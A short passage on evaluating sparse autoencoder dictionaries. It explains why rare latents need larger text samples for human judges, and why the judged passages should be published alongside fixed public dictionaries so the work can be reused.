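Rare latents also need more text. A latent that fires on 0.02% of tokens provides only 20 examples in a 100,000-token sample, and some may come from the same document. Ognev and colleagues list two such latents that both fire on "United". Judges would need enough passages to tell whether one fires on the names of countries and the other on the names of football clubs, or whether the dictionary has split a single feature in two.

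The reference would apply only to the two dictionaries the judges examined. An anatomy reference stays useful for years, but retraining either SAE changes its latents and makes the list of pairs obsolete. Evaluators should therefore choose public dictionaries that will stay fixed, and publish the judged passages along with the latents' index numbers. Other researchers could then run a new dictionary on the same passages and reuse some of the work.
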